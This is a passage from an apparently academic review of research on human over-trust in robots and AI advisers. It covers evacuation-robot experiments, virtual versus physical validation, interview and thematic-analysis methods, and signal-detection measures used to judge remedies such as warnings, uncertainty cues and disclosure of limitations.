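At Merced, all the students found safety once the robot had shut down, so they evidently knew where to go. Another way to rule out ignorance is to show people an alternative, such as a crowd going the other way, so that those who follow the robot can't be doing so because they know of no other option. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) had a virtual robot send people one way while a crowd went another. More people followed the robot when it explained itself. In another virtual test, which Wagner describes, the robot offered an exit to the right and some participants saw a crowd running to the left. More people followed a robot that led them all the way than robots that stood at corners and directed them from one to the next.

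Of the possible explanations, these experiments test the robot's apparent purpose least. The Georgia Tech robot had its job written on its side. A volunteer could reasonably think that a robot built for emergencies is connected to the building's alarms and can locate the fire, even if it is bad at finding a conference room. Following it would then show functional specificity rather than over-trust. Wagner makes a similar case for building such robots, because exit signs can't change when a route is blocked, but a robot might have information about the blockage.

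To test this explanation, a researcher could remove the words from the robot or give it a different job, such as delivering the post, and see whether people still follow it when the alarm sounds. A stricter test would let people watch the robot fail in a fire drill, so that they had seen it do badly at the task they were about to trust it with. The robot at Merced got lost, which is a failure at something close to the skill it needed later, so following it is harder to justify than following the robot at Georgia Tech.

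### Can a virtual fire replace a real one?

These controls all need extra groups of participants, and physical evacuations are hard to stage even once. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), which follows on from the Georgia Tech work, explains that it moved to virtual reality because an evacuation study needs an emergency that is as realistic as possible and because many factors remained unexplored. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues give similar reasons for building a virtual testbed for life-or-death emergencies, and add that it can record how far people keep from the robot. But Wagner warns in a set of slides that virtual tests may not capture how visceral such situations are, and the conflicting results from the online maze and the smoky corridor justify the warning.

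*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports a preregistered virtual-reality recreation of an earlier physical experiment. In both versions, people followed a robot to a place where they sat and read an article. A fire alarm then sounded, and the robot tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit, although familiar ones were nearby. People's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot corresponded closely between the two versions.

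This gives more reason to trust the results of the Merced study, which also used an immersive building, an alarm and a robot that set off in the wrong direction. It also suggests that the maze and corridor results differed for some reason other than one setting being virtual, possibly because people in the maze study were presented with the choice in advance.

The researchers also used the virtual data to predict where people would walk in the physical building, with an average error of 0.42 centimetres. The error is presumably that small because the model was predicting each person's position only a moment ahead. Such predictions are useful for helping a robot avoid collisions with people, but they don't show that the model can predict which exit a person will choose.

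A match between virtual and physical results is stronger evidence when more people were tested. Physical evacuations with robots tend to be small. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), for example, analysed data from 14 people in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*. If 11 of 14 people followed the robot in the real building and 7 of 14 did in the virtual one, the difference would not be statistically significant. To show that two settings are equivalent, researchers have to say beforehand how large a difference would matter and then test enough people to exclude a difference that large.

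Evacuation studies without robots also give partial support. *Using virtual reality to study pedestrian exit choice behaviour during evacuations* found that people chose exits similarly in a field experiment and in 360-degree video on a smartphone headset. Shipman, Majumdar and colleagues studied hostile emergencies in *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms*, and write that nobody has yet published a full validation of such experiments.

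The robot-guided comparison also leaves out what makes the Merced study worrying. People heard an alarm, but the robot did not lead them towards flames or gunfire, and no ethics board would let researchers build a physical version in which it did. Both halves of the comparison also used volunteers who had agreed to take part in research. If people follow robots partly because they trust a university not to hurt them, they will do so both in the headset and in the corridor, and the two results will agree. An unannounced drill in an office or a hall of residence, with a robot the occupants already know from daily use, would be closer to a real emergency than either experiment.

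## What do interviews and open answers add to the numbers?

All 26 people in the main Georgia Tech evacuation followed the robot. That count doesn't show whether they trusted it, missed the exit sign or thought the smoke was fake, but researchers can ask them. In another study, researchers learned only through interviews that some of the students who let a robot through a secure door had considered the possibility of a bomb.

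### Collecting explanations

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher asks everyone a few prepared questions and follows up on answers that seem important. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 80 students who had worked with a robot dog, with open requests such as "describe the robot". Such requests let people bring up trust themselves, although these students had just filled in a trust questionnaire.

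Thinking aloud means saying what is on one's mind while working. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) had 28 people guard computer servers with the help of patrolling robots. Half the participants worked in real buildings and half in a virtual copy. The researchers kept asking participants where they were heading and why. This captures people's reasons before they know how things will turn out, but talking takes attention and may slow them down.

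A researcher can also play back a recording, pause it at a particular moment and ask what the person was thinking. Dallas and colleagues similarly returned to notable moments in their final interviews. People find it easier to explain one decision than their trust in general, though they may describe what they see on the screen instead of what they remember.

Open survey questions cost less than interviews. Everybody answers the same question, so researchers can count the answers, but they can't ask people to explain puzzling ones.

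Field observers watch people use a robot in its normal setting. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) describes Mutlu and Forlizzi's study of a hospital delivery robot, which found that people fitted the robot into their work in very different ways. Other researchers analyze video of a single encounter in detail. Observation can show that a nurse always walks ahead of the robot, but researchers have to ask her to learn her reasons.

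### From answers to themes

Researchers commonly study interviews and open answers through thematic analysis, a search for patterns of meaning across many answers. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke divide the work into six phases. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) applied these phases to interviews with 31 disabled university students who had tried a Pepper robot and a smart speaker as sources of support.

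1. Get to know the material. The researcher corrected the transcripts and watched the videos.
2. Code it. The researcher picked out relevant passages and gave each a short label, such as "Breaks it down" for a student who liked how the options came one at a time.
3. Group the codes into possible themes.
4. Check the themes against the passages and the whole set of interviews, and merge, split or drop those that don't fit.
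5. Define and name each theme. This analysis ended with five, including how much social effort the interaction took and whether the student felt in control.
6. Write the report, usually with quotations so that readers can judge the themes for themselves.

Research teams divide the analysis differently. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of robot failures, one researcher coded about a fifth of the answers to draft a list of codes. In *Tackling the Scaffolding Paradox* (2026), three researchers each went through all six phases of the analysis and met to settle their differences.

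### What agreement between coders establishes

Researchers often measure how well two coders agree with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders each label 80 of 100 remarks as "trusts the robot" and the other 20 as "doubts it", and they agree on 90 of the remarks. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

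Manor and colleagues report a kappa of 0.84 for three coders who first agreed on the themes and then coded some interviews separately. The figure shows that people who have discussed the themes can apply them consistently, but three colleagues who expect the same result could also agree on a misreading. According to Halpin (2025), in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*, many researchers assume that using several coders makes an analysis more valid, when it may only make it more consistent.

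Braun and Clarke's reflexive thematic analysis doesn't aim for agreement between coders, because it treats themes as the product of a researcher's interpretation. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, say that whether to establish reliability at all is often debated. It should depend on the claim being made. If a researcher reports that 68 per cent of people expressed trust, another coder should get about the same count, but one clear passage is enough to report a reason that nobody had thought of.

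A language model can act as a second coder, but its labels can resemble a person's and still omit something important. Markelius and colleagues gave the same interviews to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. One student feared that robots might hold sexist, racist and ableist views. The human code mentioned ableism, while the model's code mentioned "AI bias and discrimination". This pair scored highest of all on a computed measure of similarity in meaning, at 0.639, even though the model's code left out "ableism", the most important word in a study of disabled students.

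The human coder can miss things too. Another student said they liked being listened to and wished the robot would help write an essay. The human coded only the first point and the model only the second. Markelius and colleagues count this against the model, but each coding left out one of the student's points.

### One player in the Frost Hollow

*The Frost Hollow Experiments* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) compared behaviour in a virtual-reality game with a written account of that behaviour. The player stands on a warm spot in the snow to fill a heat gauge, which takes about 27 seconds, and raises a hand controller overhead to turn a full gauge into a point. About every 20 seconds, a cold wind blows for four seconds. It empties the gauge within a fifth of a second if the player is still near the spot, so the player has to step away just before the wind arrives.

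A co-agent, a program that learns when the wind is due, warns the player by making one controller buzz. The researchers built two, which differed only in how they divided the time since the last gust. One used equal half-second steps and learned slowly, while the other used steps that grew longer, which made it less precise but faster to learn. Both started every five-minute trial with nothing learned. When gusts came at regular intervals, the fast learner gave useful warnings from about the second gust, and the slow learner only after the sixth or seventh.

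The obvious way to measure trust numerically is to subtract the time of the buzz from the time the player leaves the spot. The result is positive if the player waited for the warning and negative if the player left before it. It was nearly always positive with the fast learner and often negative with the slow learner, as if the player trusted only the fast one.

This measure has a flaw that is visible without the player's notes. If a player ignores every buzz and always leaves three seconds before the wind, the score is +2 for a co-agent that buzzes five seconds before the wind and −2 for one that buzzes one second before. The fast learner tended to buzz earlier, so some of the difference may have come from the co-agents' timing instead of the player's trust.

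The player's notes, written after each session, showed uses of the buzz that the measure had missed. Sometimes he left on his own count and used the buzz as a "checksum" to test that count. This could explain why, with regular gusts, the wind hit him less often than when he had no co-agent, even though he seemed to ignore the slow learner. A negative interval can therefore come from a player who is using the signal.

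He also wrote that he was sometimes "racing the pulse". If his gauge was almost full when the buzz came, he stayed and tried to cache the point before the wind arrived. The researchers checked the game's records and found 14 points cached between a buzz and a gust, 13 of them with the fast learner. This difference could reflect stronger trust in the fast learner, but its early warnings also left more time for racing. A companion paper, *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues, 2021), concedes that racing may not be a fair sign of trust. To compare the two co-agents fairly, we would need to know how many chances he had to race with each. If he had 65 with the fast learner and five with the slow one, for example, he took a fifth of them with each.

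Only one person took part, a 40-year-old member of the research team, because the pandemic prevented the researchers from recruiting others. He played 90 trials without knowing which co-agent he had, and a colleague analysed his notes without seeing the game data. The large number of trials makes the results more precise only for him. His results are enough to show that a person can use a signal without waiting for it, so the sign of the interval is not a safe measure of trust, but they can't show how common this is. He also knew how the programs learned, which most players wouldn't. His notes cover whole sessions, so nobody can match a remark to a particular co-agent.

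The player's notes suggest that fatigue also led him to rely on the co-agent. He found counting tiring and thought he stopped sooner than he should have. Pilarski and colleagues can't say whether he stopped counting because he trusted the co-agent, or trusted it too early because he wanted to stop. They suggest giving future players a second, optional task that demands attention, since players who take it up have to leave the timing to the co-agent.

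### A robot that contradicts a person's memory

With more people, researchers can compare the reasons behind different choices. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 online participants a video of a family healthcare robot. The robot says it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers the time as 5 p.m. Participants imagined themselves as the user and chose what to do.

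Each viewer saw one of four versions. The robot was either sociable, with greetings and gestures, or businesslike. When the user questioned the time, the robot either repeated its information (low transparency) or used its records to explain it, mentioning an iPad and a family sharing account (high transparency).

The robot's time was chosen by 113 people and the time from the user's memory by 53, while ten chose neither. Neither transparency nor sociability had a significant effect on the choice. Trust ratings didn't explain it either. People who followed the robot rated its performance 4.68 out of 7, and those who followed the user's memory rated it 4.25, which was not a significant difference.

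The open answers separated the two groups much better. Wang and colleagues asked viewers to list possible reasons for the conflict and then pick the most likely one. The table shows the share of viewers who gave each of the four most common reasons at each level of transparency.

| Likeliest reason | People | Low transparency | High transparency | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 63 | 50% | 22% | 87% |
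| The robot was at fault | 35 | 20% | 19% | 46% |
| Somebody else changed the information | 35 | 5% | 35% | 34% |
| The clocks had changed | 16 | 13% | 6% | 63% |

The robot's explanation made people much less likely to blame the user and much more likely to suspect a relative. These answers cast doubt on the conclusion that transparency did not affect whether people followed the robot. If people with the same reason had followed it equally often at both levels of transparency, the change in reasons alone would have cut the share who followed it from about 72 to 57 per cent. The actual shares were 69 and 59 per cent. The study may have been too small to detect a real effect of that size.

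Wang and colleagues conclude that people tended to over-trust the robot at both levels of transparency. Their best evidence is that 28 of the 70 people who blamed the robot or thought somebody had changed its information followed it anyway. But the video never shows whether 4 p.m. or 5 p.m. was right, and a relative might have updated the schedule correctly.

The coding has a similar problem. "The user made a mistake" covers both people who thought the user had misremembered the time and people who thought the user had entered the wrong time into the robot. Following the robot makes sense only for the first group. The categories record who was to blame, but to test for over-trust, researchers need to know which time each person believed.

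People also chose a time before they gave a reason, so some may have followed the robot first and decided afterwards that the user must have forgotten. This rationalising can't account for all the answers, because the explanation changed people's reasons far more than their choices. Researchers could measure its effect by asking half the viewers for a reason before they choose.

### The same score for different reasons

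Dallas and colleagues found no significant difference in trust ratings between people in the real buildings and people in the virtual copy. With 14 people in each group, this is weak evidence that trust was equal, and the interviews suggest that the two groups based their trust on different things. People in the real buildings called the robots "glorified security cameras" and wanted to see intruders for themselves. People in the virtual copy trusted the robots because the alerts had been accurate. If so, one false alarm should damage trust more in the virtual copy.

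The recordings also showed that people in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room, while those in the virtual version patrolled. This difference in strategy didn't show up in the task scores because both groups protected the servers about equally well. However, the coders knew which group each person was in and may have found differences partly because they were looking for them.

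Manor and colleagues used interviews to explain a surprising result. Their robot dog helped students search for cubes. It was either good or bad at finding the right ones, and it either followed the student and reacted to each find or kept its distance. The dog then recommended answers to nine puzzles, and five of its answers were wrong. Students whose dog had been bad at searching but attentive accepted its wrong answers about as often as students whose dog had searched well. Students whose dog had been bad at searching and inattentive accepted fewer wrong answers.

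In the interviews, students described the attentive dog's failures and excused them, which suggests that its attentiveness hadn't distracted them from the failures. One student said the dog was like her, because she didn't always get things right either. Making the failures more visible would therefore do little to reduce students' reliance on the dog.

An interview can also show that people prefer a robot without trusting it. People in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) preferred a robot that adapted its apology to them, and some called the apology sincere, but they also described the robot as unreliable because it had failed.

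### When people can't say why

People may sincerely explain their behaviour in a way that leaves out an important cause. In *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025), 44 students thought an experiment was over when a robotic table rolled in with a tablet and invited them to answer 300 questions. Those who met a table 95 centimetres high answered 133 questions on average, while those who met one 132 centimetres high answered 81. In the interviews, students said they wanted to help or were curious, and no one attributed their compliance to the robot's features.

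The effect of height was only just significant (p = 0.05), so the experiment needs repeating. If the effect is real, the students' answers were incomplete but not necessarily false. Students may well have wanted to help, and wanted to help more when the robot was short, but each met only one robot and had nothing to compare it with. Interviews are a poor substitute for experiments when looking for causes that differ between groups.

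Politeness can also distort answers, since participants may praise a robot because they think the interviewer built it or hopes that it works. Psychologists call this the good-subject effect, and Faber and colleagues followed a strict interview protocol to limit it. It also helps if the interviewer had no part in building the robot and asks about particular events ("What did you do when it stopped?") rather than general opinions ("Did you like it?").

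### Putting both kinds of evidence together

Dallas and colleagues used a convergent design. They collected numbers and explanations in the same sessions, analysed them separately and then compared the results. Pilarski and colleagues also gave the two analyses to different people, so that neither analyst could look for what the other had found.

The comparison is most useful when made one person at a time, because group averages can hide who said what. For example, a researcher could film the woman in the kitchen, ask her before each job how many of ten such items the robot would handle safely, and go through the recording with her before she learns whether anything broke.

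| Item | What she does | Her forecast | The robot in tests | Her explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plates | Hands them over and turns away | 10 out of 10 | 99% | It has never dropped one |
| Wine glasses | Hands them over and turns away | 10 out of 10 | 80% | They are no harder than plates |
| Crystal bowl | Washes it by hand | 10 out of 10 | Not tested | It was her grandmother's |

Her forecast and explanation both suggest that she acted as she did because the bowl is valuable, although from her behaviour alone she seems to distrust the robot with crystal. With the wine glasses, her forecast shows that she expects too much of the robot, and her explanation suggests that she has generalised from plates.

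When the columns disagree, the researcher should treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it with new data. The 13 late points in the Frost Hollow came from the same games as the notes that prompted the search, so they illustrate the player's account but don't test it independently. The woman's explanation is easier to test. If she is judging glasses by the robot's record with plates, watching it handle 20 glasses and break four should lower her forecast for glasses and leave her forecast for plates unchanged.

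## What would show that over-trust has been reduced?

A person's over-reliance on a robot can fall without her learning what the robot is bad at. If the woman in the kitchen watched her robot break four glasses out of 20, she would learn that it handles glasses badly and would probably hand it fewer. If the robot instead announced every morning that it makes mistakes, she wouldn't learn which tasks it does badly. She might still hand it fewer glasses, but she might also start washing the plates herself, although it handles those almost perfectly.

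*Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) notes that under-trust can lead people to disengage from a robot or to check its work needlessly. Researchers who want to show that they have reduced over-trust therefore also have to show that they haven't made people distrust the robot in general.

### Less trust or better judgement

Suppose a robot guides people through a building in many trials. They follow it 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 80 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Researchers then try two remedies, a general warning and practice with the robot's typical failures. The table shows invented results, with sensitivity (d') and the response criterion (c) calculated as before. The last column assumes that the robot is right in 80 of 100 trials.

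| | Follow when it is right | Follow when it is wrong | d' | c | Good decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95% | 80% | 0.80 | −1.24 | 80 |
| After the warning | 79% | 50% | 0.81 | −0.40 | 73 |
| After the practice | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 | 86 |

Both remedies cut over-reliance from 80 to 50 per cent. But the warning only makes people more reluctant to follow guidance. They are no better at telling right guidance from wrong, and they make fewer good decisions than before. After the practice, people follow right guidance as often as before, and their ability to tell it from wrong guidance, measured by d', has doubled.

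More reluctance can still be an improvement if mistakes have serious consequences. If following right guidance gains a person 1 point and following wrong guidance loses 9, people lose 68 points per 100 trials before either remedy, 27 after the warning and 14 after the practice. They had been following too readily for those stakes, so the warning helped. But d' limits how much reluctance can help. With a d' of 0.80, even the best possible criterion would gain only about 7 points per 100 trials, compared with about 33 for a d' of 1.64.

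Making people more reluctant to accept advice does harm when they are already too cautious, a fault that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* calls "reflexive suspicion". *Beyond AI advice* found a similar fault in ten datasets on decisions such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with their first answers, people accepted its advice in 34 per cent of the cases where it was right and 20 per cent of those where it was wrong. These rates give a d' of about 0.43 and a criterion of +0.63, which indicates a bias towards rejecting the advice, although the AI was right in more than 60 per cent of the disagreements. A warning would probably have made these people's decisions worse.

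### What the experiment needs

To calculate d', researchers need trials in which the agent is right as well as trials in which it is wrong. The staged evacuations mostly lack trials in which the robot is right, so researchers can't tell from them whether a remedy would also stop people from following a robot to safety. Researchers also need many trials. With 20 of each kind, one person's d' after the practice in the example would have a standard error of roughly 0.5, so researchers would have to average over many people to detect the improvement reliably.

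Researchers should test people before and after the remedy, and give a comparison group the same trials without it, because people may improve through experience alone. The trials before and after the remedy must also be equally difficult. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a study of training in how to recognise AI-generated images, used two sets of images in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any difference in difficulty.

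That study also shows why the criterion matters. The training session contained 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, so the analysts might have just learned to call more images fake. But d' rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while the criterion moved only 0.12 towards "fake", which was not significant. The analysts were judging images, not deciding whether to rely on an agent, but researchers could evaluate a robot's training programme in the same way.

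As in any test for over-trust, the researchers must also know how reliable the agent is, and preferably how well people do without it.

The team's final accuracy can't replace these measures, because a team can become more accurate overall while accepting more of the AI's mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time.

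Finally, researchers should test people again weeks or months later. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that the most important case is the user who comes to over-trust a robot after many routine handovers, and that single-session studies can't detect it. If the remedy is a cue from the robot, researchers should switch it off for part of the later test to see whether people have learned anything or only respond to the cue.

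### What researchers have tried

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, selected 96 papers from more than 1,000. They included only experiments that compared people's trust with what the system could do, and excluded those that only tried to raise or lower trust. The interventions in these experiments came at three different times.

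| When | What researchers did |
|---|---|
| Before use | Described the system's abilities, reliability or faults, or gave people a training phase |
| During use | Showed warnings, confidence levels or explanations, or changed how the system communicated |
| After use | Told people how well they or the system had done, or how they had been relying on it |

Most often, the researchers checked whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one, a test that people can pass while trusting both too much. Other researchers correlated trust with reliability, which is better but has a similar weakness. Only 18 papers included a measure of how far people's behaviour departed from the ideal. In one, by Jensen and colleagues, people could search images for dangerous vehicles themselves or delegate the search to an automated aid. From the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and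 accuracy, the researchers could work out that delegating 18 images was too many and delegating ten was too few.

Wischnewski and colleagues call the results mixed and do not count how often calibration improved. Such a count would be hard to interpret, because a result that passes the most common test might fail a stricter one.

Some findings suggest that people overreact to failures. When a system's reliability fell from 100 to 80 per cent, people rated it as less reliable than a system that had been at 80 per cent all along. A remedy that exposes people to failures could therefore turn over-trust into under-trust. Researchers would notice this only if they also tested whether people still followed the system when it was right.

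The survey found 61 laboratory studies and 40 online studies but no field studies, so it contains no evidence about what happens in homes or workplaces. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which groups interventions by whether they inform people, make them think or build their skills, also concludes that they may not work.

### Warnings at the right moment

A general statement that a robot can make mistakes is the easiest warning to give, but it may do little to reduce over-trust. In Murray's account of the drone-mission experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, about two thirds of people let the robot change their minds even though they had been told that its advice could be wrong. Everybody received the warning, so the experiments can't show whether people would have given way even more often without it.

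The best case for warnings comes from an experiment in which they appeared only when people seemed to be relying on a machine too much. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had people fly a simulated drone along a road and inspect it for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose to let the drone inspect the road automatically or to look at the picture themselves. For the first six checkpoints after a short practice, the weather was good and the drone was right 90 per cent of the time. Then a thunderstorm began and the drone's reliability fell to 50 per cent. A gauge on the screen showed its reliability throughout.

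Okamura and Yamada defined over-trust as believing that the drone is better at the task than oneself when it is actually worse:

P(trust) > P(self-estimate) and P(own) > P(drone).

P(trust) is how reliable the person thinks the drone is, and P(self-estimate) is how well the person expects to do by hand. P(own) and P(drone) are the actual success rates of the person and the drone. The researchers inferred the first inequality from behaviour, assuming that anyone who chose automatic inspection thought the drone would do better. They built the second into the task by making the drone inspect less reliably than most people in the storm. This worked, since people's own inspections in the storm were right 86 per cent of the time.

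Whenever a participant chose automatic inspection during the storm, the program flagged the choice. It gave a cue if it had also flagged a choice at either of the previous two checkpoints. One group saw a red warning triangle and another heard a falling tone. A third group read the message "This choice might not be a good idea", and a fourth saw a cartoon drone whose eyes showed its state. A control group got no cue. The table covers the 116 people who inspected at least 15 checkpoints. The storm figures come from the six checkpoints at which everyone but the controls could receive a cue.

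| Cue | People | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | d' in storm | Accuracy in storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

The control group hardly changed its behaviour, despite the thunder, the poor visibility and the falling gauge. All four groups with cues inspected significantly more by hand in the storm than before it. But only the group that read the message did significantly better than the control group in both how often it inspected by hand and d'. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because it referred to the person's choice, while the other cues only signalled caution.

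In this experiment, d' measures how well the person and the drone together distinguished roads with potholes from roads without, unlike in the earlier example. The drone's own d' in the storm was only 0.1, so people who used the drone less would tend to raise the team's score even if they couldn't tell which of its reports were wrong.

The message did make people respond to a change in conditions. They relied on the drone while it performed well and much less once it performed badly, as temporal specificity requires. However, the weather never cleared, so the study could not test whether the message had taught people to distrust the drone in general. A third period, with good weather, would have tested this by showing whether people kept inspecting by hand.

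Some people may also have chosen automatic inspection to save time. The researchers estimated that inspecting all 22 required checkpoints by hand would take 550 seconds, but the limit was 510. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that people use automation for reasons other than accuracy, and propose weighting P(own) to allow for this.

A kitchen robot could give a similar warning about wine glasses only if tests of both the robot and its owner had shown that the owner would handle the glasses better. A robot with those results could also refuse to handle the glasses, which would prevent the breakages without changing what its owner believes about its ability.

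### Expressing uncertainty

People who are warned about a storm learn that the drone has become worse in general, but to raise d' within the same conditions, they need some sign of which individual results are likely to be wrong. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, tested whether a voice could provide that sign. According to their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model, trust depends on how well people can predict a machine's errors, so making the machine look or sound human should help only if it helps people predict those errors.

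Students had to identify the type and heading of 96 ships seen through a simulated periscope. An adviser called SAM gave its answer, which they could accept or replace with their own. SAM was right half the time. It appeared as either a humanoid robot or a camera eye, and spoke in one of three voices. The first was monotone. The second rose and fell like human speech, but at random. The third fell when SAM was right and rose, as if asking a question, on any part of the answer that was wrong.

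Carter and colleagues counted accepting right advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, so their d' measures what the earlier example requires. Among the 93 students they analysed, d' averaged 4.54 with the meaningful voice, 2.16 with the random one and 2.06 with the monotone. SAM's appearance made little difference (3.06 for the humanoid and 2.87 for the eye).

Students who heard the meaningful voice also reported more trust in SAM than those who heard the monotone, and more confidence in the advice they accepted than either of the other groups. So an intervention can make people much better at rejecting wrong advice while also raising their trust. A researcher who expected a successful remedy to lower trust ratings would have wrongly concluded from these ratings that the meaningful voice made over-trust worse.

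The size of the effect depends heavily on the experiment's design. The voice rose every time SAM was wrong and never when it was right, which no real robot could manage. Students in that group had also learned what the tones meant and practised telling them apart. The experiment shows that people can use a perfect error signal once it has been explained to them. It did not test how well they would use a signal that is right three times out of four.

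All the students knew that SAM worked well in clear weather and badly in haze and fog, especially at long range. It was always right in clear weather, always wrong in fog and right half the time in haze. Somebody who accepted all its advice in clear weather, none in fog and a random half in haze would have a d' of about 1.9, close to what the two groups without a meaningful voice achieved. They could have done better by considering distance in haze. SAM was right on 67 per cent of near ships and 33 per cent of distant ones, which implies that in haze it got every near ship right and every distant one wrong. Students learned the correct answer after each ship, but there was little evidence that these two groups got better at predicting SAM's errors, so half an hour of experience alone evidently didn't teach them the rule.

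Real systems express uncertainty less perfectly, and the benefit depends on how accurate their confidence is. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied how well-calibrated and miscalibrated confidence scores affect people's decisions, and they note that little earlier research had compared the two. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can help people more than a more accurate one if its confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, suppose a person can do a job correctly 75 per cent of the time. If a robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time and gives no sign of its failures, the best policy is to leave every job to the robot. If a robot succeeds only 80 per cent of the time but always asks for help before a failure, the person can do the remaining 20 per cent of jobs, and the combined success rate is 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 95 per cent.

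Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, ran a similar comparison. People worked with two image classifiers, both 80 per cent accurate, that asked for help when the classifier's confidence was low. One classifier judged its confidence using a separate network trained to recognise the classifier's mistakes, while the other used its ordinary probabilities, which are a poor guide to whether it is right. People trusted the self-assessing classifier more, and Warmsley and colleagues report less over-reliance and under-reliance with it. The two rounds of the experiment had only eight participants each, recruited at the laboratory that built the system, so the result needs repeating with other people.

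Showing people that a machine's confidence is unreliable can backfire. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), information about the AI's confidence and performance helped people notice when the two didn't match. They then trusted the AI less, rejected its suggestions and did worse at the task. As with the general warning in the example, people correctly learned that something was wrong but not in which situations it mattered.

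A robot can also express uncertainty through movement. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) describes work in which researchers derived a hesitation pattern from people's reaching movements and programmed it into a robot arm. It also warns that being unsure is different from being incapable. A kitchen robot may be certain that an object is a wine glass and still be unable to hold it safely. If the robot hesitated only when its camera image was unclear, it would reach for the glass without hesitating, and its owner would have no warning that the glass might break.

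### Disclosing limitations

Telling people in advance what a system can't do seems the most direct way to prevent over-trust. The best evidence for this in the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues comes from Khastgir and colleagues, who told people what self-driving vehicles could and couldn't do. People trusted the vehicles more but had fewer accidents in the low-capability ones, so the information seems to have improved how they used them.

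A larger study from 2026, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, is less encouraging. In it, 418 people in the UK each judged 15 predictions by an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. One group got little introductory information, three saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, and a fifth saw both kinds and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's answer a great deal.

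The warning about limitations did not lower trust. People who received it rated their trust in the individual predictions at about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 for the group with little information. The two groups' general trust in the system did not differ after the researchers controlled for individual differences, such as readiness to trust AI. Perhaps the warning made the developers seem honest. The extra examples may also have raised trust, since ratings did not differ significantly between the group that received the warning and the group that saw the same two kinds of example without it.

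The researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and several measures of the AI's performance. Disclosure made a significant difference on three of the six measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. But higher ratings bring people closer to the truth only if they had been underestimating the AI, so these results are not evidence of reduced over-trust. Participants also never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the study can't show whether disclosure would have changed what they did.

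The cases people saw seemed to matter much more than the introduction. Each person received one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case trust was. The introduction added about 3 per cent. The researchers infer that people noticed how well the AI was doing. However, the AI's accuracy differed between the sets, so even someone who rated their trust at 70 for every case would be better calibrated on some sets than on others. The sets explained only 6.4 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which suggests that people noticed much less than the 31 per cent figure implies.

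The evidence that explanations reduce over-trust is no stronger. *Beyond AI advice* analysed 16 experimental conditions in which an AI explained its judgements, covering more than 50,000 decisions, and found no clear overall change in either d' or the criterion. In the healthcare robot study, Wang and colleagues saw what they interpreted as over-trust whether or not the robot explained itself. Transparency probably helps most when people are told where a system fails in terms they can act on, as in the vehicle study, and least when they have to work that out from an explanation of the system's reasoning.

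### Practice with a physical robot

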